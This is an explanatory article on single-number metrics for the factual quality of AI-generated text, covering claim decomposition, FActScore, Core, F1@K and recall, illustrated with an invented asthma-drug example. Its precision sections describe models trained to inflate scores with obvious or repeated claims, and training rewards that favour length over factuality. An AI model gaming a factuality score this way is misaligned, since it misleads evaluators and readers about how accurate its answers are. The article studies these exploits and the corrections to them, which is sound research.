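# Single-number metrics for the factual quality of AI-generated claims

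## What a factual claim is and what a score can say about it

Factuality metrics are numbers that summarize how well the statements in a text agree with evidence. Researchers and developers apply them mostly to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text to write new text and can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Some metrics, such as FActScore, measure the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. ROUGE and BERTScore instead measure the answer's similarity to a text already accepted as correct. Every such score depends on earlier choices about what counts as a claim and as evidence for it.

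### Claims

A claim is a statement in an answer that evidence can show to be true or false. "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" is a claim, unlike "mountains are lovely." Many sentences fall somewhere between. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to detect factual claims in political speech, found that earlier researchers disagreed about how to treat opinions, and that some discarded them all. Ni and colleagues keep an opinion if it contains something checkable, because adding "I believe" to "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" does not make the sentence harmless. Their test is whether a statement gives enough detail to guide a search for evidence, so "MIT is a good university" is less verifiable than a statement about MIT's place in a named ranking.

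Tools differ in what they count as a factual claim. *VERISCORE* (2024), a metric for long answers, skips advice, fiction and opinion, and defines a claim as a description of a single event or state with the details that identify it. The extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use outside tools, accepts any assertion that could be true or false and errs toward extracting too many claims rather than too few. Two tools can therefore find different numbers of claims in the same answer before any checking begins.

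### From an answer to a number

Most current scores come from a procedure that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant framework for checking long answers. A program splits each sentence *S* into claims *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ and searches for a set of evidence *E*ᵢ for each claim *c*ᵢ. A checker, which is a program or model, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim and assigns a label *y*ᵢ, either "supported" or "not supported". The last step combines the labels into one result.

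A language model usually does the splitting, called decomposition. It tries to produce atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, so that the checker can catch an error without rejecting the rest of the sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, but also further, into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". In practice, the number of claims varies widely between methods. In experiments by Magomere and colleagues, FActScore's splitting prompt produced about 23 claims on average, their own method about 8, and a rival method fewer than 2.

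Splitting can also remove context that the checker needs. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence describes a man named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but the claim extracted from it is only "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a different Miller, who designs buildings, and the checker would then accept the claim on evidence about the wrong man. To test whether missing context matters, they propose adding it back, repeating the search, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

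The evidence source is the text that the checker compares a claim against. It may be an encyclopedia, a set of search results or a document that the user supplied. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how to train models on facts they already hold, checked answers about people's lives by using an LLM to compare each claim with the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. One of the four methods in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses five Google results per claim. A true claim that Wikipedia omits can fail when checked against Wikipedia but pass when checked against Google results.

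Some metrics replace the open search for evidence with a reference answer that the evaluators take as correct. The Factual Correctness metric in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* splits both the system's answer and the reference into claims, then counts the claims that appear in both, only in the answer, and only in the reference. The last count captures omissions, which a search for evidence on each stated claim would miss. However, a true claim counts as an error if it is missing from the reference.

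Claim scores can also be combined into a single number in different ways. The Google-based method in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* scores each claim from 0 to 1 and reports the mean. Magomere and colleagues use a stricter rule that counts a sentence as supported only if all of its claims are. A sentence with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0.9 under averaging and 0 under the stricter rule.

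Older pipelines also judge each claim alone. *EAVer* (2026), a checker that decides when a search is worthwhile, groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse, but it still gives each claim one of two labels.

### Entailment and LLM judges

The usual definition of "supports" comes from logic, where one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* stresses that entailment does not make the conclusion true, since the premises may be false. It also separates entailment from inductive support, which is weaker. For example, if every swan observed so far has been white, the next one is more likely to be white, but this is not guaranteed.

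Researchers in language processing use a looser version, called textual entailment or natural language inference. One text entails another if a person who read the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Entailment need not hold in both directions. "All forty members voted for the plan" entails "the plan won a majority", but not the reverse. Evidence may entail a claim, contradict it or do neither. A checker with only two labels puts the last two cases together under "not supported", so its score cannot distinguish claims that the evidence refutes from claims that it does not settle.

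Small models trained for the purpose can do this checking. Evaluators also use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade another model's answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people and models rate summaries, uses a typical prompt. The judge receives a document and one sentence of a summary, and must answer 1 only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 when in doubt.

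How well an LLM judge works depends on the task. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 extracted claims by hand for whether the original sentence entailed them. An LLM judge disagreed with them on 5, while an older inference model disagreed on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another. The sample was small and the task was narrow, and the judge was given the relevant text. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a study of training models to give more factual answers, is much more critical of using LLM judges to grade whole long answers, because the judges tend to invent facts themselves.

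### Why people want one number

A single score lets readers rank models, and *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of fact-checking research, names direct comparison as the main attraction of numerical metrics. But a single score can also hide differences between models. Google's FACTS Leaderboard tests models on images, remembered facts, web search and supplied documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) says that looking at the four results separately gives the most complete insight, but it also averages them into one headline score so that readers can compare models and follow progress. In its December 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.1 and GPT-5 scored 61.8, although GPT-5 led by 77.7 to 63.9 on web search and trailed by 55.8 to 63.2 on remembered facts. Training can also require a single number. In reinforcement learning,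 a program adjusts a model so that its answers earn a higher reward, and each answer's reward has to be a single quantity. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own training method with two that take this reward from a claim checker.

### Four properties of a claim

Most readers hope such a score measures truth. A true claim can still fail its reader in four ways, through problems with its grounding, certainty, coherence or applicability.

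A claim is **grounded** if it rests on evidence that supports it and that a reader can trace. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for this. A statement *s* passes for a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would accept "According to *P*, *s*". For example, the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out passes if the passage gives his date of birth and the album's release date, even though the reader must do the subtraction.

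Suppose an answer correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and links to a page about kangaroos. The claim is true, answers the question and deserves its confident tone, but it is not grounded in the linked page. Conversely, *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a model can be consistent with a set of documents that are not factual. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) found that some researchers used "factuality" to mean agreement with the world, while others used it to mean agreement with the source text.

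A summary can make a true claim that its source document does not support on its own. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries, with a separate class for those that the document entails only when combined with outside knowledge. For example, one summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters, where the article mentioned only his green jackets. The sentence is true, and a reader who knows golf would find it fully supported. About 9% of the sentences fell into this class, so a score can change noticeably depending on whether the checker allows outside knowledge, even if the summaries stay the same.

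**Certainty** is the confidence that an answer's wording expresses in a claim. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), a study of how well models identify an author's commitment to an event being true, uses five labels: certainly true ("confirmed"), probably true ("might", "likely"), probably false ("doubted"), certainly false, and unknown. It also separates the author's commitment from that of anyone the author quotes.

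A true claim can be stated with too much certainty. If the only evidence that a shop has closed is one anonymous blog post, an answer might link to the post and state the closure as fact. When the shop has in fact closed, that answer is true, relevant and easy to trace to its source, but the evidence only justifies saying that the shop has "reportedly" closed. The level of certainty can also be right when a claim is false. Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so a forecaster whose "90% likely" predictions come true nine times in ten is well calibrated despite the one that fails.

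**Coherence** is a property of a set of claims. The claims must be consistent, follow from one another where the answer says they do, and together give a true account. Suppose a system is asked what happened to a bridge in March and replies, "A lorry hit the bridge on the 3rd. The council closed it on the 4th." Both claims are true, well sourced and relevant, and neither is too confident. But the council had scheduled the closure a year earlier, for repainting, and nearly every reader will believe that the lorry caused it. If the answer had used the word "because", the causal link would have been a false claim, provided that decomposition preserved it. To avoid losing such links, the splitting method of Magomere and colleagues first identifies relations of cause, time and comparison, then tries to keep them in the claims it extracts.

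Coherence is easy to confuse with fluency, which is how grammatical and smooth the prose is. For example, "The museum closes on Mondays, so Monday morning is an ideal time to visit" is fluent but makes no sense, while a clumsy list of notes can be coherent.

**Applicability** means that a claim holds for the question, person, place and date at issue. Suppose someone asks on a Sunday whether the library is open today, and the answer is "The library opens at nine on weekdays", with a link to the library's own page. The claim has no other fault, but it doesn't cover Sundays. Whether a claim applies can depend on the date alone. Rashkin and colleagues point to sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which have no definite meaning unless we know when they were said. Harrison died in 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and is true now. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*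 reports the same problem on a larger scale during training, where a very detailed answer had high factual precision but little relevance to the question.

This fourfold division is a convenient way to sort failures, not an established standard, and other researchers divide the subject differently. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) work largely with claims from sensor data. In *Knowledization*, they first ask whether the available observations could settle a claim, and only then whether the observations support it and which source deserves the credit. They too hold that confidence cannot substitute for support.

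### The asthma example

In real answers the properties often fail together, as they do in the following invented case. A parent asks whether an asthma drug works for an eight-year-old. One source reports seven facts:

- Researchers tested the drug in a randomised trial.
- The trial took place in 2019.
- It compared the drug with placebo.
- There were 412 participants.
- Attacks fell by 18%.
- All participants were adults.
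- The authors call the result preliminary.

Two systems reply.

> **Answer A:** "In a 2019 randomised trial of 412 patients, the drug cut attacks by 18% against placebo [1], so it works for children [2][3]."

> **Answer B:** "It has been tested only in adults [1], so whether it works for a child is not known."

In both answers, link 1 leads to the source. Links 2 and 3 in Answer A open pages about the drug, but those pages do not mention children. We also assume that nobody has run another trial, so B's word "only" is accurate.

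Answer B serves the parent better. Answer A has more detail, and everything before its last clause is correct, but only that clause answers the question, and no evidence supports it. The two extra links don't support it either. The word "so" presents the clause as a consequence of a trial in adults, but it doesn't follow from that trial. The clause is also unqualified, although the trial's conclusions were tentative even for adults. The drug may work for children, but A would then have been right by luck. B leaves out the 18% fall, which a fuller answer could have offered as a reason for further research, but it gives the parent the fact in the source that bears most directly on an eight-year-old.

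## Factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports

The simplest way to score the two asthma answers is to count how many of their claims hold up against the evidence. Factual precision is the number of supported claims, *S*, divided by the number of claims the answer makes, *T*:

precision = *S* / *T*

An answer with eight claims, six of them supported, has a precision of 0.75. If an answer makes no claims, *T* is zero and precision is undefined, so evaluators need a separate rule for systems that decline to answer.

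### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) turned this fraction into *FActScore*, a widely used metric for long answers. They counted claims instead of sentences because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in their tests mixed supported and unsupported information. They tested the metric on biographies, which tend to contain specific facts, and used Wikipedia as evidence because it covers people fairly well.

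The researchers picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, while Perplexity AI could search the web. After the researchers removed refusals, InstructGPT split each biography into a draft list of atomic claims, which human annotators corrected. A second group of annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Each biography's score is its share of supported claims. A system's FActScore is the average over all the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't affect it and a biography with five claims counts as much as one with fifty.

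ChatGPT's FActScore of 58.3% is the 50.0% labelled supported divided by the 85.8% left after removing refusals. That 85.8% includes the 8.3% labelled irrelevant, so irrelevant claims lowered the score. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. All three did worse on obscure people, with ChatGPT falling from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. They also made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

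Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their program splits the text into claims with InstructGPT, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim, and uses a language model to classify the claim as true or false. Their reported error rate of below 2% is the gap between a system's automatic and human scores, using whichever checker worked best for that system. One checker missed ChatGPT's human score by 0.4 percentage points and Perplexity AI's by 9.9. Mistakes on individual claims can also cancel out in the overall score. As a checker, ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so the scores it produced were too high.

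The choice of checker affects models' scores more than their ranking. In the results that Min (2023) released with the FActScore software, GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1 with one recommended checker and 59.9 with the other, while ChatGPT's scored 71.6 and 60.4. The two models swapped places, but the checkers' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across all the models tested.

The software also includes a length penalty that the paper's definition lacks. By default, it lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or roughly two sentences, but users can switch it off. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that without the penalty, an answer with a single correct fact would score 100% and beat an answer with 99 correct facts out of 100.

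FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Min and colleagues warn against using the metric where facts are debatable or sources often conflict. Medical questions can have both problems, and the asthma example shows what can go wrong when all claims count equally.

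### Scoring the asthma answers

Answer A says that the trial was randomised, took place in 2019, compared the drug with placebo, and had 412 patients, that attacks fell by 18%, and that the drug works for children. The source supports the first five of these six claims, so A's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Answer B claims that researchers have tested the drug only in adults, which the evidence supports, and adds that nobody knows whether it works for children. If the splitting program treats that addition as an admission of ignorance rather than a claim, B scores 1/1.

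This narrowly ranks the better answer first. If the program did extract "It is not known whether the drug works for children", a strict checker might reject it, because the source reports who took part in one trial and does not discuss what remains unknown. B would then score 1/2 and fall behind A. FActScore's default length penalty would also put B behind A, because it lowers the score of a one-claim answer far more than that of a six-claim answer.

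Precision does reflect A's fault. The claim about children is the only one that fails, as the list of labels shows. The stricter rule from the first section, which rejects a whole sentence for one bad claim, would give A zero, the same score as an entirely invented answer. But a parent who sees only 0.83 will not learn that the unsupported claim was the answer to the question. A would also have scored 0.83 if its only error had been the year.

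### Repeated and obvious claims

A writer can raise precision without correcting anything, by adding more supported claims. If Answer A repeated "The trial took place in 2019" ten more times, 15 of its 16 claims would be supported and its precision would rise from 0.83 to 0.94, even though the advice about children would still be unsupported.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far this can go. They wrote a few sample biographies by hand in two bad styles. One stated only obvious things about the person, and the other repeated easy facts in new words and listed alternatives where the writer was unsure. They then prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to write more texts in each style, and trained both Mistral and the weaker GPT-2 on these texts. After training, the models wrote in the bad style when given an ordinary request for a biography.

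The table gives the average FActScore for each kind of biography, first as the standard method calculates it and then with Core, the correction Jiang and colleagues propose.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.68% |
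| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2 scored far above ordinary Mistral by stating the obvious. It gained much less from repetition. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat that fact.

They also tested whether padding could cover up errors by changing about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies into false ones, then appending sentences from the trained models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. With Core, their scores stayed fairly stable and never passed the originals' scores.

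After a text is split into claims, Core selects a subset of them to send to the checker. Most of the selected claims must follow from the sentence they came from, which removes claims that the splitting program made up. No selected claim may entail another, so eleven copies of a sentence count once, and Core drops "Michael Collins was a pilot" if the list already includes the claim that he piloted the Apollo 11 command module.

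Among the subsets that meet these conditions, Core looks for the one with the most information. The user, or a language model, first lists statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A claim *c* then has the weight

*w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | obvious statements)

where *P* is the probability that *c* is true given those statements. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely for any famous person weighs about 0.01, and one that is 1% likely weighs about 4.6. Core chooses the subset with the largest total weight, and can also discard claims that the obvious statements already entail.

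The weights also deal with answers that hedge by making contradictory guesses. Suppose an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, and a program splits this into the full statement and its two halves. One half must be true, so counting the halves would give some credit to a writer who knows nothing about the coin. Core selects the full statement for checking instead, because its weights assign more information to an impossible statement than to its two halves combined. The full statement is false, so the answer scores zero.

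Core would bring the padded Answer A's score back to about 0.83 but no lower, because A's original six claims are neither duplicates nor obvious. Core also lowers the scores of text that wasn't written to inflate them. Jiang and colleagues scored Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions with SAFE, a metric that checks claims against Google results, and Core reduced the score from 83.4% to 71.3%. Core depends on other models to judge entailment and probability, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it stops every trick. Padding can also arise unintentionally when developers use a score as a training reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found rewards that favour length, format or brevity over factuality, a problem discussed in the later section on training.

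### How the splitting method changes the score

Since *T* is the number of claims that a program extracts, the precision of the same answer depends on how finely the program splits it. A coarse splitter might turn Answer A into two claims, one that contains the whole trial result and one about children, for a score of 1/2 (0.50). A finer one might add that the drug has been in a trial, that the trial had patients and that the patients had attacks, for a score of 8/9 (0.89).

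In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of splitting text into claims, using biographies that 12 models had written for the FActScore study. They counted how many extracted claims the original sentence supported, whether or not Wikipedia agreed. The average per biography ranged from 20.0 for one method to 42.3 for their own, which aims to give each claim a single property or relation. FActScore's method produced about 32. The biographies' FActScores also changed with the method, and the method that split the text most finely gave lower scores than most of the others.

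Some of the extra claims were mistakes by the splitter. One method in the comparison, which used a grammatical parser, turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", a claim that Wikipedia is unlikely to support explicitly. The original sentence supported only 86% of this method's claims. Precision counts such failures against the model that wrote the biography. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Doing so raised the FActScore in nearly all of their comparisons.

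Metropolitansky and Larson found even larger differences when they applied four extraction methods to answers from Microsoft Copilot, which cover many more subjects than biographies do.

| Method | Claims extracted | Share entailed by the answer and question |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% |

By this count, about 3,000 of DnD's claims did not follow from what Copilot had written. VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful, but they covered only 56% of the checkable details in the text, and errors in details that a method doesn't extract can't lower precision. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, covered 88%.

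Claimify also checks whether a sentence is clear enough to verify. It first removes material that evidence could not settle, then looks for ambiguity, and splits the sentence into claims only if readers would agree on its meaning. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or one field at each. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking a claim that the writer never made, but a vague falsehood may not lower the score.

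Even a faithful claim can get the wrong verdict if it has lost its context. Metropolitansky and Larson found that restoring this context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine. Some verdicts changed from supported to unsupported and others changed the opposite way, so the total may stay about the same even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

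The choice of splitter affects some texts' scores more than others. Jiang and colleagues scored their biographies with both FActScore's splitter and the finer one from Wanner and colleagues. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0% and 53.9%, respectively, but those full of obvious claims scored 83.0% and 75.9%. Comparisons between models are therefore safest when every answer goes through the same splitter and checker, though the result may still depend on the splitter.

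### Unsupported claims and contradicted claims

Precision usually counts a claim that the evidence refutes the same as one that the evidence doesn't address. Answer A's claim about children is unaddressed, because the trial had no child participants. If the source had reported that the drug failed in children, Answer A would have been much more dangerous, but its precision would still have been 5/6.

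Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For example, one biography said the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023, but Wikipedia gave 2020. In another 7 cases, the annotators read the whole page and found no mention of something they expected to be there, such as an actor's gifts to charity. Three more were annotation errors, typically because the information was on a different Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also reports that FActScore labels some supported facts as unsupported, and it uses Google to recheck claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

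Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, separate the two kinds of failure. They took questions from Cochrane reviews, which assess all the relevant studies on a medical question, and asked AI systems to write a conclusion for each. A language model split each conclusion into claims, and another labelled every claim as supported, not supported or contradicted by the review. If *C* is the number of contradicted claims, their formula is

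precision = (*S* / *T*) × (1 − *C* / *T*)

A contradicted claim thus lowers an answer's score twice, because it is missing from *S* and adds to *C*. An answer with six supported claims out of ten scores 0.60 if the other four are merely unsupported and 0.36 if the review contradicts them. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) similarly deducts more when an answer contradicts content it should include than when it leaves that content out.

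The penalty for a single error is still mild. If the source had contradicted Answer A's claim about children, A would have scored 5/6 × 5/6, or 0.69. Multiplying the two parts also hides which of them caused a low score. An answer with 20 claims scores 0.60 whether 12 are supported and none contradicted, or 15 are supported and 4 contradicted, though a patient would have good reason to prefer the first.

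Jung and colleagues tested the systems on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. In the main test they blocked access to the Cochrane reviews, so the systems had to draw conclusions from other evidence. In the original group of systems, OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research had the highest precision, 0.467. Newer models did better overall, but none exceeded 0.49 on any of the study's measures under these conditions. Depending on the system and its access to the web, between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. Common mistakes included reversing a treatment's effect and misstating the quality of the evidence.

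Consumer products had similar problems, although nothing stopped them from finding the reviews.

| Product | Precision | Conclusions with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 59% |

OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, had the highest average precision of the three, but about half of its conclusions contradicted the review on at least one point, which a doctor couldn't learn from the average alone.

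These figures measure agreement with one review, so some unsupported claims may be true and may come from studies the review left out. The labels are also less certain than FActScore's first assumption requires. Two medical doctors agreed on only 69% of the claims they both labelled, and the model that did the final labelling agreed with them about as often. Still, strict labelling alone doesn't explain the low scores. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, the conclusions scored 0.95 on a combined measure of precision and coverage.

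### The case for precision

Defenders of precision can fairly reply that many of these complaints are about how people use it. Min and colleagues present FActScore as a measure of one aspect of factuality. They recommend reporting it with the refusal rate and the average number of claims, which would show when a system scores well by saying little. VeriScore's F1@K, explained in the next section, includes the number of supported claims in the score.

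Later versions have also fixed some of the faults. Core removes duplicates and obvious claims, the filter from Wanner and colleagues removes claims that the splitter invented, and the formula from Jung and colleagues adds an extra penalty for contradictions. Other faults are harder to fix in a method that checks claims one at a time. For example, it can accept every sentence in a biography that mixes up two people with the same name, a problem covered in the section on coherence.

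The strongest argument for precision is that calculating it produces a list of claims, each labelled as supported or not. A general mark of 8 out of 10 would leave the author of Answer A to guess what was wrong. With a precision score of 5/6, an editor can see that the unsupported claim is "the drug works for children", and can delete it or look for a trial that included children.

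## Recall and F1, which count what an answer leaves out

Precision doesn't account for missing facts. If a third system told the parent only that "the trial took place in 2019", its precision would be 1/1, higher than Answer A's, but the parent would learn nothing useful. The usual remedy is to measure recall, the share of the required facts that an answer includes.

A program measures precision by counting the claims in the answer. Recall is harder to measure because someone must first decide what a full answer would have contained. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to identify a definite set of facts a response should include. Evaluators therefore choose a reference text, a set of sources or a target number of facts, and their choice strongly affects the score.

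### Recall against a reference list

If a reference list has *N* facts and the answer states *M* of them, recall is *M* / *N*. Evaluators usually combine recall (*R*) with precision (*P*) in their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 average 0.55, but their F1 is only 0.18. A system therefore can't score well by making one safe claim, or by making as many claims as possible to cover the reference.

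*Factual Correctness*, a metric in the open-source evaluation toolkit Ragas, reports F1 by default. It uses the three counts from the first section: claims in both texts (true positives, TP), only in the answer (false positives, FP) and only in the reference (false negatives, FN). Precision is TP / (TP + FP), and recall is TP / (TP + FN). In the toolkit's example, the answer says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the reference adds that it is 1,000 feet high. Precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67.

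Users of Ragas can also choose how much detail the splitter keeps. Suppose the reference has a sentence describing Marie Curie as a Polish and naturalized-French physicist and chemist who did pioneering research on radioactivity. At the low setting, the splitter turns that sentence into two claims, that she was a physicist and that she researched radioactivity. An answer can then leave out her nationality and her chemistry without lowering its recall.

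### Scoring the asthma answers

The seven facts in the asthma source can serve as the reference list. Answer A states five of them, and Answer B states one, that all participants were adults. The table also includes the one-sentence answer about the trial's date.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5/6 (0.83) | 5/7 (0.71) | 10/13 (0.77) |
| Answer B | 1/1 (1.00) | 1/7 (0.14) | 2/8 (0.25) |
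| "The trial took place in 2019" | 1/1 (1.00) | 1/7 (0.14) | 2/8 (0.25) |

B scores slightly higher than A on precision, but A scores far higher on F1, even though it gives the parent unsupported medical advice. B's F1 is the same as that of a sentence that doesn't address the question.

This result comes from the reference list, not from errors by the splitter or the checker. The list contains whatever the source reports, and every item counts equally, so the participants' age and the year of the trial are each worth one seventh of the recall. A list written with the parent's question in mind might have contained only the fact that all participants were adults. Answer A would then have scored 0 and Answer B 1.

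The OECD catalogue describes this kind of metric as essential where misinformation could have significant consequences, although the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. One such case is a question about a child's medicine, where the metric is safe to use only if the reference fits the question.

F1 can also give the same score to answers with very different faults. Suppose the reference has ten facts. An answer that states five of them and nothing else has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5. An answer that states all ten and adds ten false claims has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.0. Both have an F1 of 0.67, so a reader would need to see precision and recall separately to know that everything in the first answer is true and half of the second is false.

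### F1@K, recall without a list

Writing a reference list for every question is slow. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the list with a target number. It splits an answer into claims with a prompt adapted from FActScore's, rewrites vague claims so that each makes sense alone, discards those it judges irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the target, then

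*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and ordinary precision. An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so a refusal lowers a system's average, whereas FActScore leaves refusals out of its average.

SAFE's users choose *K* themselves. *VERISCORE* sets *K* for each type of question to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. *K* was 32 for LongFact (prompts that call for long answers about objects and concepts), 11 for ordinary user conversations with ChatGPT, and 4 for questions that mostly need short answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scores long answers against a fixed *K*, so its scores also depend on the choice of *K*.

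Answer A has five supported claims out of six. At *K* = 5 its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.91, but at *K* = 10 its recall is 0.5 and its F1@K is 0.63. Answer B's F1@K is 0.33 at *K* = 5 and 0.18 at *K* = 10. A leads at both settings, but in other cases changing *K* can reverse the order. For example, a short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has an F1@K of 0.90 at *K* = 10 and 0.60 at *K* = 20, while a long answer with 20 out of 30 scores 0.80 at both.

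In the *VERISCORE* tests, a version of GPT-3.5 had the highest precision of the 16 models on LongFact, at 90.8%. But its answers averaged about 10 sentences, which limited its recall, and its F1@K was 64.7. Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, wrote about 22 sentences per answer and had an F1@K of 70.3, despite a precision of only 64.4%. A ten-sentence answer may deserve a lower score when the prompt calls for a long one. But the researchers acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs, and that it penalizes short, direct answers to questions that don't need length if other models pad their answers with extra information.

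Any supported claim counts towards *K*, whether or not the reader needs it. Suppose Answer A also named five hospitals that took part in the trial, and the evidence supported all five names. It would then have ten supported claims out of eleven, and at *K* = 10 its score would rise from 0.63 to 0.95. It would still tell the parent, without support, that the drug works for children. SAFE's relevance filter might keep the hospital claims, since they concern the trial. *VERISCORE* drops that filter because it removed claims worth checking.

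Dejl and colleagues object that F1@K doesn't show which facts are missing. A median *K* also depends on which models are in the test. If an evaluator adds several wordy models, *K* can rise, which can lower every other model's recall even though their answers haven't changed.

### Finding the missing facts in source texts

Dejl and colleagues return to using a list of facts, but have a language model compile it from a set of background texts. Their comprehensiveness score is the fraction of listed facts that the answer covers. They compare three ways of finding these facts.

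- **Entailment.** A model splits the answer and the background texts into short statements and removes background statements that aren't relevant to the question. A background statement counts as covered if a statement in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements.
- **Questions.** A model writes questions about the content of all the texts, answers them from the response and from each background text, and compares the answers.
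- **End to end.** A model receives the question, the background texts and the response together, and lists the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method needs a lot of computing, with 4,450 comparisons for 20 statements from the answer and 50 from the background texts. The researchers tested all three methods on two collections of conflicting texts, where they knew which texts each response reflected, and the entailment method did worst. The best end-to-end version gave scores consistent with this information 85% of the time, and the best question-based version did so 81% of the time. The end-to-end method's results depended more on the choice of model, and irrelevant material in longer texts sometimes caused errors.

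They then scored models' answers to 500 questions from Reddit, each paired with three background texts from the web. The most comprehensive model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method. Both methods ranked the same models first and last, but readers need to know which method produced a score to interpret it.

For Answer A, such a method should report that the answer omits two facts, that all participants were adults and that the authors call the result preliminary. The parent needs both facts, so the list of omissions would be more useful than the score.

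The approach assumes that the background texts contain all the key information. The researchers warn that if the texts contain misinformation, a model may be penalized for rightly leaving it out. A language model still judges which information is important. In the entailment method, it rates each background statement's relevance, and those that score at least 3.5 out of 5 stay on the list and count equally.

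### Giving some facts more weight

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) weights facts by importance. Its system retrieves documents for a question, extracts facts from them and merges near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). The system rescales each rating to between 0 and 1 and combines the two into an importance score. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts.

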